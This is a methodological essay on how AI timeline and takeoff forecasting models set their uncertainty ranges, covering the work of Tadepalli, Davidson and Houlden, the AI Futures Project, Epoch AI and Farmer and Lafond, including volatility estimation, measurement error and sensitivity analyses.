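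Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tests whether two ratios both exceed one, rather than simulating progress year by year. The first, efficiency returns, is the growth of AI's output per unit of computing power divided by the growth of research effort. The second, capability returns, measures whether AI is taking over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold back progress. If both exceed one, software progress accelerates without new hardware. Tadepalli draws six inputs 200,000 times and counts how often both ratios exceed one.

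| Model | Event | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Full automation of the economy before 2100 | 89% |
| Davidson and Houlden | At least 3 years of AI progress within one year | 57% |
| | At least 3 years of AI progress within four months | 41% |
| | At least 10 years of AI progress within one year | 18% |
| | At least 10 years of AI progress within four months | 12% |
| AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's inputs | From automated coding to superintelligence within one year | 26% |
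| | From automated coding to superintelligence within three years | 43% |
| | Better research taste alone makes progress accelerate | 38% |
| Tadepalli | Both ratios exceed one | 49% |

These percentages don't contradict each other, because they are about different things. Only the 89% is tied to a calendar date. The others are about what would happen after some milestone, or whether a condition holds.

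As in the small simulation, yearly shocks matter less the further ahead a forecast looks. Suppose a model has a rate uncertainty of 0.25 OOM a year, as Epoch's appendix does for algorithmic progress. Adding yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM raises the standard deviation of effective compute by about half in a three-year forecast, from 0.75 to 1.15 OOM, but by only a tenth in a twenty-year forecast, from 5.0 to 5.5 OOM. An uncertain threshold would shrink both increases.

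Leaving out shocks is therefore a reasonable simplification when a model forecasts the date of AGI and its median is twenty years away. It's riskier when the forecast is about whether AI will be speeding up research by some factor within three months. Uncertainty about a constant growth rate adds little spread over three months, so almost all the spread in such a forecast has to come from uncertainty about the current speedup.

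### Where the widths came from

Tadepalli makes the most systematic attempt to derive spreads from data. He combines four estimates of the growth of AI efficiency, in natural logarithms per year, so that 0.92 means about 2.5-fold annual growth. The estimates are 1.17 from the prices of running AI models, 0.99 from language-model training, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. He converts each source's confidence interval into a standard deviation, using the language-model training interval for the study with the lowest estimate, which reports none. He then averages both the estimates and the standard deviations, giving half the weight to the prices and a sixth to each of the others. The result is a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.40 in the logarithm.

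This procedure averages the uncertainty within each source but leaves out the differences between their estimates. Two studies with narrow intervals around very different values would produce a narrow combined interval, perhaps around a value that neither study supports. Here the estimates differ by a factor of 13. An alternative is to pick one of the four sources at random in each run, with the same weights, and draw from that source's interval. The standard deviation would then be about 1.0 instead of 0.40.

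Picking sources at random would hardly change the share of runs in which the efficiency ratio exceeds one. The share would rise from the 56% Tadepalli reports to about 57%, because extra failures from the lowest estimate roughly cancel extra successes from the highest. The 95% interval would change much more. Its lower end would fall from 0.45 to about 0.07, so the ratio could be much further below one than Tadepalli's interval suggests.

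The paper sets its other widths less uniformly. The interval for the growth of AI's task length comes from a confidence interval that METR published. The upper end of the range for research effort comes from an alternative definition that includes computing power for experiments, and the lower end mirrors it. The range for the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily AI and human work can replace each other, runs from 0 to 0.83 because estimates differ widely and none measures exactly the right thing.

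Some of these ranges also shift the centre of the forecast. Tadepalli's baseline for the elasticity is 0.61, but he draws it uniformly from 0 to 0.83, which has a midpoint of about 0.42. The baseline for another input, which describes how quickly research tasks become rarer as they get longer, is also well above the middle of its range. Capability returns are 3.45 with every input at its baseline, but the simulation's median is 2.01. This gap arises because the ranges extend further below the baselines than above them, not because the data changed. Such gaps are to be expected when comparing a model's best guess with its Monte Carlo median.

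Davidson and Houlden explain their central estimates in more detail than their ranges. They start with an r of 1.4 from a study of computer vision. They double it because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer exploit larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen over time. Each step involves judgement. Their range runs from a third of the final figure to three times it, and they do not derive the factor of three separately.

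That factor matters more for some questions than for others, as it did in the small simulation. Progress accelerates at first if r is above 1. With a factor of three, a log-uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of r, puts 58% of runs above 1. A factor of two raises this only to 63%, and a factor of ten lowers it to 54%. But the share of runs with r above 2, which makes acceleration much faster, is 13% with a factor of two, 27% with three and 39% with ten.

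The spread also depends on how a modeller uses a range. Davidson and Houlden treat 0.4 and 3.6 as hard limits, so no run can have an r of 4. If they instead treated those numbers as the ends of an 80% interval of a lognormal distribution, as Epoch does with many of its inputs, one run in ten would have an r above 3.6, and the standard deviation of log r would be about a third larger.

To estimate how far software is from its limits, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in a human brain, such as better data and better coordination between copies, and give each a range. For example, they put the gain from more data at 10-fold to 100,000-fold, and the gain from better coordination at perhaps 3-fold to 10-fold. The low ends add up to 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) and the high ends to 14. A total near either end would need almost every factor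 to be extreme in the same direction. If the factors were independent, the standard way of combining errors would give a range of about 6.5 to 11.5. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top from 14 to 10 because the high end seemed extreme and some gains might be counted twice. They then added 2 to 6 OOM for the gap between AI and human learning, which gave the final range of 6 to 16.

The spread of a total depends on how its inputs are assumed to be correlated, even if nobody states the assumption. The AI Futures Project specifies some correlations. In its model, research taste tends to improve quickly in runs where AI gets better at coding quickly. In 17% of all runs, research taste alone would shorten each successive doubling of research speed at least as sharply as in the group's earlier model. Among runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027, the figure is 35%. Part of that difference comes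 from inputs that affect both stages. If the model drew the abilities independently, early superhuman coding and fast improvement would coincide less often.

Davidson and Houlden considered the same kind of problem. They draw r and p independently, although r equals p divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so p and that rate would be more basic inputs. They argue that the best evidence concerns r directly. If p is high, ideas must also be getting harder to find quickly, or r wouldn't match what people have observed. Setting the spread on the quantity for which there is data seems right to me in principle.

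The AI Futures Project uses the most inputs and is the most open about how it chose them. Only some of the values have an empirical basis, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Some of the guessed ranges are very wide. According to a reader's summary below the post, the 90% interval for how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201. When the group did look for evidence, it often found little. For instance, it used a survey with 12 responses to check how the value of research taste varies among human researchers.

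### The case for explicit guesses

Forecasters who publish these numbers know how weak many of them are. They mainly argue that the alternative is also a guess, but one that nobody else can inspect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a model as a way to weigh considerations openly instead of "implicitly and all in our head". Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it online and see how the dates move. Davidson and Houlden offer a similar tool.

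Writing the guesses down can also expose mistakes. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its earlier model, it found that the old version had assumed, without the group realising it, that software progress never gets harder. It also found a bug in the estimate of how much AI helps researchers. Together with other changes, the corrections made the median date for full coding automation three to five years later, and the group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. This is a good argument for explicit models, although it also shows how wrong a published one can be. No choice of spreads for the old inputs would have accounted for software progress getting harder.

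Forecasters may find a model's other conclusions more useful than its headline share. Tadepalli writes that his 49% "is not the probability" of a software intelligence explosion, only the share of draws that produce one when he samples from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. He puts more weight on what the simulation implies researchers should measure next. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, warn of "garbage in, garbage out", and round 57% to about 60%. They put more trust in their broader conclusion that AI progress over a year could easily be three times faster than today, and might be ten times faster, but not thirty times faster without a major change of paradigm.

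Lifland moved his model's median date by hand. He also raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. This is a larger change than many alternative spreads would make. The model's figure and the reason for the adjustment are both public, so readers can judge each separately.

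The case against relying on these models is that guesses may determine nearly all of their output. In an April 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, drafted mainly by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues write that the extra inputs in Davidson's 2023 model are highly uncertain and "dominate the output", especially those for how fast and how far AI can take over research tasks. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either that model or Cotra's, though they credit both with making assumptions explicit. A commenter on the AI Futures Model similarly complained that it has so many inputs that a reader has to trust whoever estimated them.

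If nobody knows how quickly AI will automate research, that uncertainty affects a forecaster's intuition as much as a model, so it doesn't favour intuition. It does give readers reason to ask how the modeller chose each spread, which the documentation often explains less fully than the central values. The central values also change. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months. By August, Lifland and colleagues had added new ways of setting the threshold.

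METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is an early outside check on the AI Futures Model. It presents a smaller model that also draws its inputs from prior distributions, and finds that the larger model's conclusions hold up fairly well under simplification. This suggests that the larger model's complexity doesn't drive its results. It is weaker evidence that the widths of its distributions are right, because METR names the measurement of algorithmic progress and the link between effective compute and automation as the two main uncertainties, and both are also guesses in the larger model.

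## Estimate volatility from a short record

A modeller who has yearly figures can use two short formulas to estimate drift and volatility from the yearly changes, rather than guessing the volatility or setting it to zero. But most records of AI progress are short, and an estimate from a short record can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Drift and volatility from yearly changes

Suppose effective compute changed by these amounts, in OOM, over eight years:

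1.4, 0.0, 0.6, −0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2

The average change, 0.5, is the estimate of the drift. The squared differences between each change and this average add up to 1.76. Dividing that by one less than the number of changes and taking the square root gives the estimate of the volatility, √(1.76/7) = 0.50. Dividing by 7 rather than 8 corrects for the changes always being closer to their own average than to the true drift. These are the drift and volatility of the running example, in which effective compute has to grow by 10 OOM and 9.8% of runs are above the threshold in year 15.

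A single year can greatly affect the results. Without the first change, the drift and volatility both fall to 0.37, and the share above the threshold in year 15 falls to 0.1%.

Farmer and Lafond point out that the drift estimate depends only on the first and last levels, because everything in between cancels. Its standard error here is 0.5/√8 = 0.18 OOM, and the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.92. At a steady rate, effective compute would reach the threshold in year 11 at the top of that range and after year 120 at the bottom. Quarterly figures for the same eight years wouldn't improve the estimate, because the first and last levels would be the same.

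More frequent figures can improve a volatility estimate, because each change is another measurement of the size of the shocks. If the shocks are independent and normal, the standard 95% interval for volatility comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal draws. The interval runs from √((m − 1)/b) to √((m − 1)/a) times the estimate, where m is the number of changes, and a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight changes, a is 1.69 and b is 16.0, so the interval runs from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate.

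| Yearly changes | Interval for volatility, if the estimate is 0.5 | Share above in year 15, drift known | Share above in year 15, drift and volatility estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 to 1.44 | 1.6% to 33% | 28% |
| 8 | 0.33 to 1.02 | 2.5% to 26% | 24% |
| 16 | 0.37 to 0.77 | 4.0% to 20% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 6.1% to 15% | 13% |

The third column holds the drift at exactly 0.5 and varies only the volatility across its interval. Eight years of data are compatible with shares from 2.5% to 26%. Even with fifty years of data, longer than anyone has been training large neural networks, the highest compatible share would be more than twice the lowest. The last column uses a formula that allows for errors in both the drift and volatility estimates.

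### What thousands of hindcasts showed

That formula comes from Farmer and Lafond, who tested it against real forecast errors. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly become cheaper. For each of the other 53, they made hindcasts by picking a past year, estimating drift and volatility from the five yearly changes up to then, and forecasting every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

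To compare transistors with beer, they divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time of the forecast. For a random walk with drift, the expected square of the result is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead. The part in τ is the one already used in the small simulation, for shocks plus an estimated drift. The fraction in front is there because the volatility is an estimate too. A short record is sometimes unusually calm, and an error divided by a volatility that is far too low looks enormous. With five changes the fraction is 2. With three it is infinite, so nobody should use this method on three changes.

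For a forecast 15 years ahead based on five changes, the formula gives 2 × (15 + 45) = 120, whereas treating both estimates as exact gives 15. The typical error is therefore √(120/15) ≈ 2.8 times as large. When the estimated volatility is 0.5, it is 5.5 OOM instead of 1.9.

Calculating an outcome share requires the whole distribution of errors, not just their typical size. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors, divided by the estimated volatility and by √(τ + τ²/m), follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has fatter tails than the normal, especially when m is small. In the example, the median run in year 15 is 2.5 OOM short of the threshold, and the scale is 0.5 × √60 = 3.87 OOM, so the threshold is 0.65 scale units above the median. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom puts 28% of outcomes beyond that point, compared with 26% for a normal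 distribution with the same scale. Almost all of the rise from 9.8% to 28% therefore comes from not knowing the drift, with only a small part due to the unknown volatility.

Even this formula was too optimistic. The average squared error in the hindcasts was about twice what it predicts, and Farmer and Lafond put the difference down to autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to precede another good one. In their extended model, a shock in one year brings a further fraction θ of itself in the next. The term τ + τ²/m then becomes

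[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]/(1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors best. With that value, a shock of 0.5 OOM eventually moves the level by about 0.8, and the share in the example rises from 28% to about 32%. (The adjusted formula is only approximate when m is this small.)

Autocorrelation may not be the whole explanation. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the records themselves, it averaged only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the size of the hindcast errors. Some of even that autocorrelation may come from how the data were recorded rather than from the technologies. Many of the yearly figures are averages over a year, and averaging a continuous random walk produces a θ of about 0.27 by itself. The larger value of 0.63 could be making up for something else, such as drifts that change over time. The cause matters to anyone who wants to apply the 0.63 to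 AI, though perhaps not much to someone who only wants realistic error bars.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much the corrections can change a small probability. They had 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 in natural logarithms (about a 10% fall in price each year) and a volatility of 0.15. Counting only future shocks, the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 0.3%. Allowing for error in the drift raises it to 1.3%, and a θ of 0.63 raises it to the 5% they report. The median forecast is the same in all three cases.

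Thousands of hindcasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated copies of the whole dataset and made the same forecasts from each. With a θ of 0.63, the real errors were within the simulated range. Longer records also reduced the errors roughly as predicted, at least up to 16 changes, so old data were still worth using. Shocks with fatter tails than the normal distribution mainly affected forecasts a few years ahead.

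The choice of technologies is a weaker point. Farmer and Lafond kept a technology only if its cost fell significantly over its full record, which a forecaster halfway through couldn't have known. This rule excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster today can't be sure that an AI trend will pass the same test, so the errors in this sample are probably slightly smaller than the errors to expect in an AI forecast.

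### Borrow a volatility from other technologies

If the record is too short to estimate volatility well, the modeller can start from a reference class, a group of similar cases with longer histories. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, which they had no prior reason to expect. They suggest that technological investment might involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

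They fitted the relationship in two ways, both in natural logarithms:

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

volatility = 0.51 × (rate of improvement)^0.72

The running example has a drift of 0.5 OOM, or 1.15 in natural logarithms. The first formula gives a volatility of 0.39 OOM and the second 0.24. With a known drift, this fairly small difference reduces the share of runs above the threshold in year 15 from 4.9% to 0.4%. The straight line explains 87% of the variation on a logarithmic scale and the curve 73%, but this doesn't show which is better, because the two differ most where there are hardly any data.

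The figures for individual technologies are at least as useful as the formulas. Among the five that improved fastest, the ratio of volatility to drift was 0.99 for DNA sequencing, 0.84 for computer memory (DRAM), 0.81 for laser diodes, 0.55 for hard disks and 0.48 for transistors. These ratios are the same in any logarithm base. A reasonable first guess for a fast-moving technology is therefore a volatility between half the drift and the full drift, or 0.25 to 0.5 OOM in the example. A modeller who estimates 1.0 from eight changes could take this as a reason to suspect that the true value is lower.

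AI compute may not belong in this class, though. The fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, while the training compute of leading language models has grown by 1.6 a year. At a rate of 1.6, the straight line gives a volatility of 0.54 OOM and the curve gives 0.31, but both extrapolate beyond the sample.

The records also measure unit costs, while training compute depends on how much developers choose to spend. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 0.17 OOM a year since 2023, and the cost of training runs by 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOM. Together these come to 0.71 OOM a year, close to the observed growth in training compute. Roughly three quarters of that growth therefore comes from spending, which unit-cost records don't capture. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart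 systematically from exponential growth.

The reference class fits the remaining quarter better. The two formulas give similar volatilities for chip performance per dollar, 0.14 and 0.11 OOM. Recent progress has been uneven. Epoch AI found almost no gain until the middle of 2024, and then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Real shocks and bad measurements

The scatter in a record is a mixture of real volatility and measurement error. Suppose each year's figure for the logarithm of compute contains an independent error with standard deviation ε. A yearly change then contains two of these errors, one from each end, and its variance is

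σ² + 2ε²

If the true volatility is 0.2 OOM and the figures are typically wrong by a factor of two (ε = 0.3), the changes between successive figures have a standard deviation of 0.47. Entering 0.47 as the volatility would put 8% of runs above the threshold in year 15, instead of the correct 0.06%.

Quarterly data make this worse, because the real shock in a quarter has one-fourth of the yearly variance but the measurement error is as large as before. The extra data are therefore useful only if the measurements are accurate. In this example, a modeller who calculated volatility from quarterly changes and converted it to a yearly figure would get 0.87.

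Measurement error makes successive changes negatively correlated, because a figure that is too high makes that year's change too large and the next year's too small. Real, lasting shocks don't have this effect. In the example the correlation is −0.41, but with only eight changes its standard error is about 0.35, so the test is weak. Comparing changes over different periods also helps separate the two. Measurement error adds 2ε² to the variance of both one-year and four-year changes, while real shocks add four times as much variance over four years as over one. A modeller who knows the size of ε can also subtract 2ε² from the measured variance. An error that is the same every year needs no correction, because it cancels out of the changes.

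Estimates of AI compute have plenty of measurement error. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says that companies don't disclose exact sales of most chips, and that the dataset's estimates often have "significant uncertainty". Rounding alone can make growth hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, which implies a tripling, or growth of 0.48 OOM. But 0.2 could be rounded from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 from 0.55 to 0.65, so the growth could be between 0.34 and 0.64 OOM. Converting power into computation adds more uncertainty.

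When a record moves in steps, its measured growth is sensitive to the dates chosen. In Epoch AI's series for the world's largest AI data centre, the record stood at the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in mid-August 2024, 100,000 from 2 September, and 200,000 from 17 February 2025. It therefore grew by 25% over the six months to 16 February, but by 150% over the six months to 18 February. The difference reflects the choice of dates more than volatility.

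A change of definition can look like a shock too. In January 2026, the headline on Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was that total global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing by 0.52 OOM a year. By October, Epoch AI was reporting that new capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing by 0.40 OOM a year. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them isn't a clean measure of a slowdown. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

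### How steady is the growth of training compute?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, or a standard error of about 0.05 orders of magnitude. The interval describes uncertainty about the average growth rate, so it can't serve as an estimate of volatility. A simulation that used 0.05 as the size of each year's shock would have almost no spread.

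Volatility is hard to estimate because there are few record-breaking models. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (May 2020), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023). Compute grew by 0.65 OOM a year between the first two models and by about 0.54 between the second and third. Adjusted for the unequal gaps, these two changes imply a volatility of less than 0.1 OOM, but with only two changes, the 95% interval extends from about 0.04 to more than 2. The three models lie close to a straight line, but many sets of three points from a much more volatile process would too.

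In the same analysis, uncertainty about the drift grows quickly as the record gets shorter. Epoch AI found that compute for notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For roughly the last two years of that period, the estimate was 4.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

Even the wider intervals may be too narrow for forecasting. Epoch AI fitted trend lines and obtained the intervals by repeatedly resampling the models in its dataset. This method assumes that deviations from the trend are temporary, so that each model's distance from the line is unrelated to its neighbours'. On that assumption, the long record gives a standard error of 0.03 OOM a year. If shocks are permanent and have a volatility of just 0.3 OOM, the standard error from 14 years of data is 0.3/√14 = 0.08 OOM a year.

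The estimate also depends on which models and dates are included. For models among the ten largest at their release, Epoch AI estimated growth of 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. There was strong evidence that growth had slowed around 2018. The rate after the slowdown was 4.2-fold a year without two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo and 3.3-fold with them. The interval for the lower rate, 2.8 to 4.1, doesn't overlap with the one for the whole period. A forecaster who used only data up to June 2020 would have estimated 6.9-fold growth for these models, with an interval of 5.9 to 8.0, well above the later rate.

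### When the drift itself moves

A slowdown like that is neither a one-year shock nor a mistake about a constant rate: the rate itself changed. Suppose the drift moves by a small random amount every year and stays at its new value until the next move. A change in the first year then affects growth in every later year, a change in the second year affects all but one, and so on. If the yearly moves have standard deviation ω, they add

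ω² × τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

to the variance after τ years. For long forecasts this is about ω²τ³/3, so it grows faster than the variance from shocks or from a constant but unknown rate.

If ω is 0.05 OOM, a drift of 0.50 might be 0.55 or 0.45 a year later. By year 15 these changes add 3.1 to the variance, almost as much as the 3.75 from yearly shocks of 0.5 OOM, and raise the share above the threshold from 9.8% to 17%. By year 30 they add 24, compared with 7.5 from the shocks. Nobody could detect them in eight years of data, because the drift would typically move by about 0.14 over that time, less than the standard error of 0.18 for the drift itself.

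Econometricians have long known that the variance of a forecast grows faster than yearly shocks alone would make it grow. According to Farmer and Lafond, Sampson showed in 1991 that error in the estimated drift adds a term in τ² to this variance for a random walk, for a fixed trend line and for more general kinds of noise. A modeller who believes deviations from the trend are temporary therefore still has to allow for the τ² term. Farmer and Lafond also cite several studies in which error bars based on how well a model fits past data were too narrow for its forecasts.

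For technology costs, the evidence suggests that the drift is fairly stable. Errors in the hindcasts grew at about the rate that a constant drift implies, up to 20 years ahead, and Farmer and Lafond saw no need for a model in which errors grow faster, though their data included some clear changes of trend. For training compute, the slowdown around 2018 and the dependence on spending are reasons to expect the drift to move more. An ω of zero is hard to defend in a forecast that runs for decades, although it would make little difference over three years.

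### The interval for algorithmic progress

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so there is no series of yearly changes to calculate a volatility from. Researchers instead infer an average rate over several years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give one of the more recent estimates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model completes half the time, and ask how much of its growth more compute can explain.

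To find out, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. Within a family, the time horizon rose with training compute to the power of about 0.45, so ten times as much compute made it nearly three times as long. Across all models, time horizons have grown faster than this relationship and the growth in compute would imply. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms:

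algorithmic progress = (growth of time horizon)/0.45 − growth of training compute

The estimate is 1.27 a year in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61. This means the computation needed for a given result falls 3.5-fold a year, but the true figure could be from twofold to 37-fold. In orders of magnitude, the estimate is 0.55 a year and the interval is 0.29 to 1.57.

The interval extends much further up than down because the formula divides by an uncertain number. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the estimate rises from 1.27 to about 2.0 when the exponent is 0.1 lower, but falls only to about 0.8 when the exponent is 0.1 higher. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution because the exponent comes from only two families. In their theory, algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

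Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one score for each model and measured how the score rises with compute within three generations of Llama. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but it is 5-fold with the first generation, 4-fold with the second and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. Including the uncertainty in each, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Llama 3.1 is also one of the two model families used in the estimate from time horizons, so the two studies aren't independent.

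None of these intervals measures how much algorithmic progress varies from year to year. They belong in a simulation as rate uncertainty. The interval from Whitfill and colleagues has a standard deviation of about 0.33 OOM a year, if we ignore its asymmetry. Adding it to the running example as rate uncertainty, alongside a volatility of 0.5, puts 32% of runs above the threshold in year 15. Mistakenly treating it as a second yearly shock would put 14% above it.

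The formula for algorithmic progress subtracts the growth of training compute, so overestimating that growth by 0.1 makes the estimate of algorithmic progress 0.1 too low. These errors cancel when the two rates are added to get the growth of effective compute. A simulation that draws the rates independently leaves out this cancellation and makes the total somewhat too uncertain.

### How elicited ranges compare

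When data are this thin, many modellers ask experts for a range instead. Anson Ho's personal estimate of algorithmic progress is a good test of whether such ranges are wider or narrower than measured ones. The table compares his estimate with the measurements, including three that Tadepalli collected.

| Basis of the estimate | Central rate (OOM a year) | Interval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
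| Time horizons | 0.55 | 0.29 to 1.57 (95%) | 0.33 |
| Benchmark scores, three Llama generations | 0.78 | 0 to 1.7 (full range) | – |
| Language-model training | 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.80 (95%) | 0.14 |
| Prices of running AI models | 0.51 | 0.19 to 0.83 (90%) | 0.20 |
| Computer vision | 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.90 (95%) | 0.19 |
| Anson Ho's judgement | 1.0 | 0.30 to 1.70 (80%) | 0.55 |

Ho's range is the widest, and his central rate is the highest. The extra width seems justified because an overall judgement must allow for disagreement between methods and for the chance that none of them measures quite the right thing. A modeller who used the standard deviation of 0.14 from language-model training would be assuming that this method is the right one and that the rate from 2012 to 2023 still holds.

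Experts don't always give ranges this wide. Farmer and Lafond compared their solar forecast with interviews of experts. The individual ranges in one set of interviews looked narrow, while the probabilities in another were broadly similar to those in the forecast. The comparison was loose because some of the experts were forecasting the cost of solar electricity rather than of panels. Expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, so a range centred on them would have had to be very wide to include the actual cost.

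The period the expert had in mind also matters. A range for average growth over the next T years already includes the shocks of those years, so its variance is s² + σ²/T, where s is the rate uncertainty and σ is the volatility. If a standard deviation of 0.55 OOM refers to a five-year average and the volatility is 0.5, the rate uncertainty is √(0.55² − 0.5²/5) = 0.50, so the correction is small. If the expert was thinking only of next year, the rate uncertainty is √(0.55² − 0.5²) = 0.23, less than half the 0.55 the modeller would otherwise have entered.

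## Find which inputs move the share

Estimating one width carefully takes work, and a large model has dozens. Sensitivity analysis, which examines how a model's output changes with its inputs, helps a modeller decide which widths are worth that work. It also helps a reader see which guesses a published share depends on.

### Put in someone else's guesses

The simplest test is to replace some inputs with other people's estimates and run the model again. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's 2023 model. The replacements came from a 2022 tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts. Their predictions included how much the largest AI experiments would cost and how fast image-recognition algorithms would improve.

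| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Growth in spending (% a year) | 34 to 91 | 6.4 to 11 | 5.7 to 19.5 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| **Median date for transformative AI** | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| **Share by 2050** | 70% | 38% | 49% |
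| **Share by 2070** | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| **Share by 2100** | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending had the largest effect on the share, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' inputs lower the share by 32 points for 2050 but only 14 for 2100.

This swap changed both the centres and the widths of the ranges. The superforecasters' range for spending growth is centred on 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.20 for Epoch's, and is about an eighth as wide. Most of the delay probably comes from the lower centres, but the test can't separate the two effects. The tournament's ranges are also 90% intervals, while Epoch's are 80% intervals. Entering a 90% interval as an 80% one makes the distribution 28% too wide.

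The forecasters also directly estimated the chance of transformative AI for 2070, in a survey that defined it as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy. The superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. For the superforecasters, swapping the inputs closed only 23 of the 72 percentage points between Epoch's share and their direct estimate. The remaining gap could come from the inputs that Hadshar didn't change, the form of the model, or the different definition.

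*Now THIS is forecasting* (Convergence Analysis, May 2024) tests two of those remaining inputs, the polled ones that set the compute requirement. The version of the model in these tests had a median date of 2033.

- Changing the 80% interval for the slowdown factor, which describes how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039.
- An interval of 2–5 for the same factor moved it to 2076.
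- Multiplying both ends of the range for the judge's tokens by ten, as if an AI had to imitate ten scientific papers instead of one, moved it to 2057.

Changes in the opposite direction had much less effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. The model gives little weight to requirements that existing training runs have already met, which limits how early the median can be.

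These tests changed the intervals' midpoints as well as their widths. On a logarithmic scale, the interval 5–100 is narrower than 6.6–433, but its midpoint is 22 instead of 53. An interval of 19–152 would halve the width without moving the midpoint.

Inputs that look well measured can also move the share. The Direct Approach uses a scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its own experiments. Epoch's researchers tried to replicate the fit and got different values. They also calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points to get the precision it stated, and it probably had around 400. Convergence Analysis put the new values into a notebook version of the model, which gives later dates than the interactive one. The median moved from 2054 to 2044, and the share by 2050 rose from 43% to 62%.

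A model's own revisions are harder to interpret. In October 2023 Epoch AI updated its ranges for spending growth and algorithmic progress. Hadshar's default results, from before that update, are a median of 2036 and a 70% share by 2050. Epoch's current results are 2029 and 85%. But Epoch also changed how it handled runs that don't reach the threshold this century, and in August 2023 it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. The seven-year shift in the median therefore can't be attributed to the new ranges alone. Measuring their effect would require running the current code with the old ranges.

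### Sensitivity tests of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project ran a sensitivity analysis of its December 2025 model. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR who discussed the model with the group, summarised which inputs matter in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The date of fully automated coding is very sensitive to whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. It also depends on the current doubling time and on the time horizon that full automation requires. The time from fully automated coding to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

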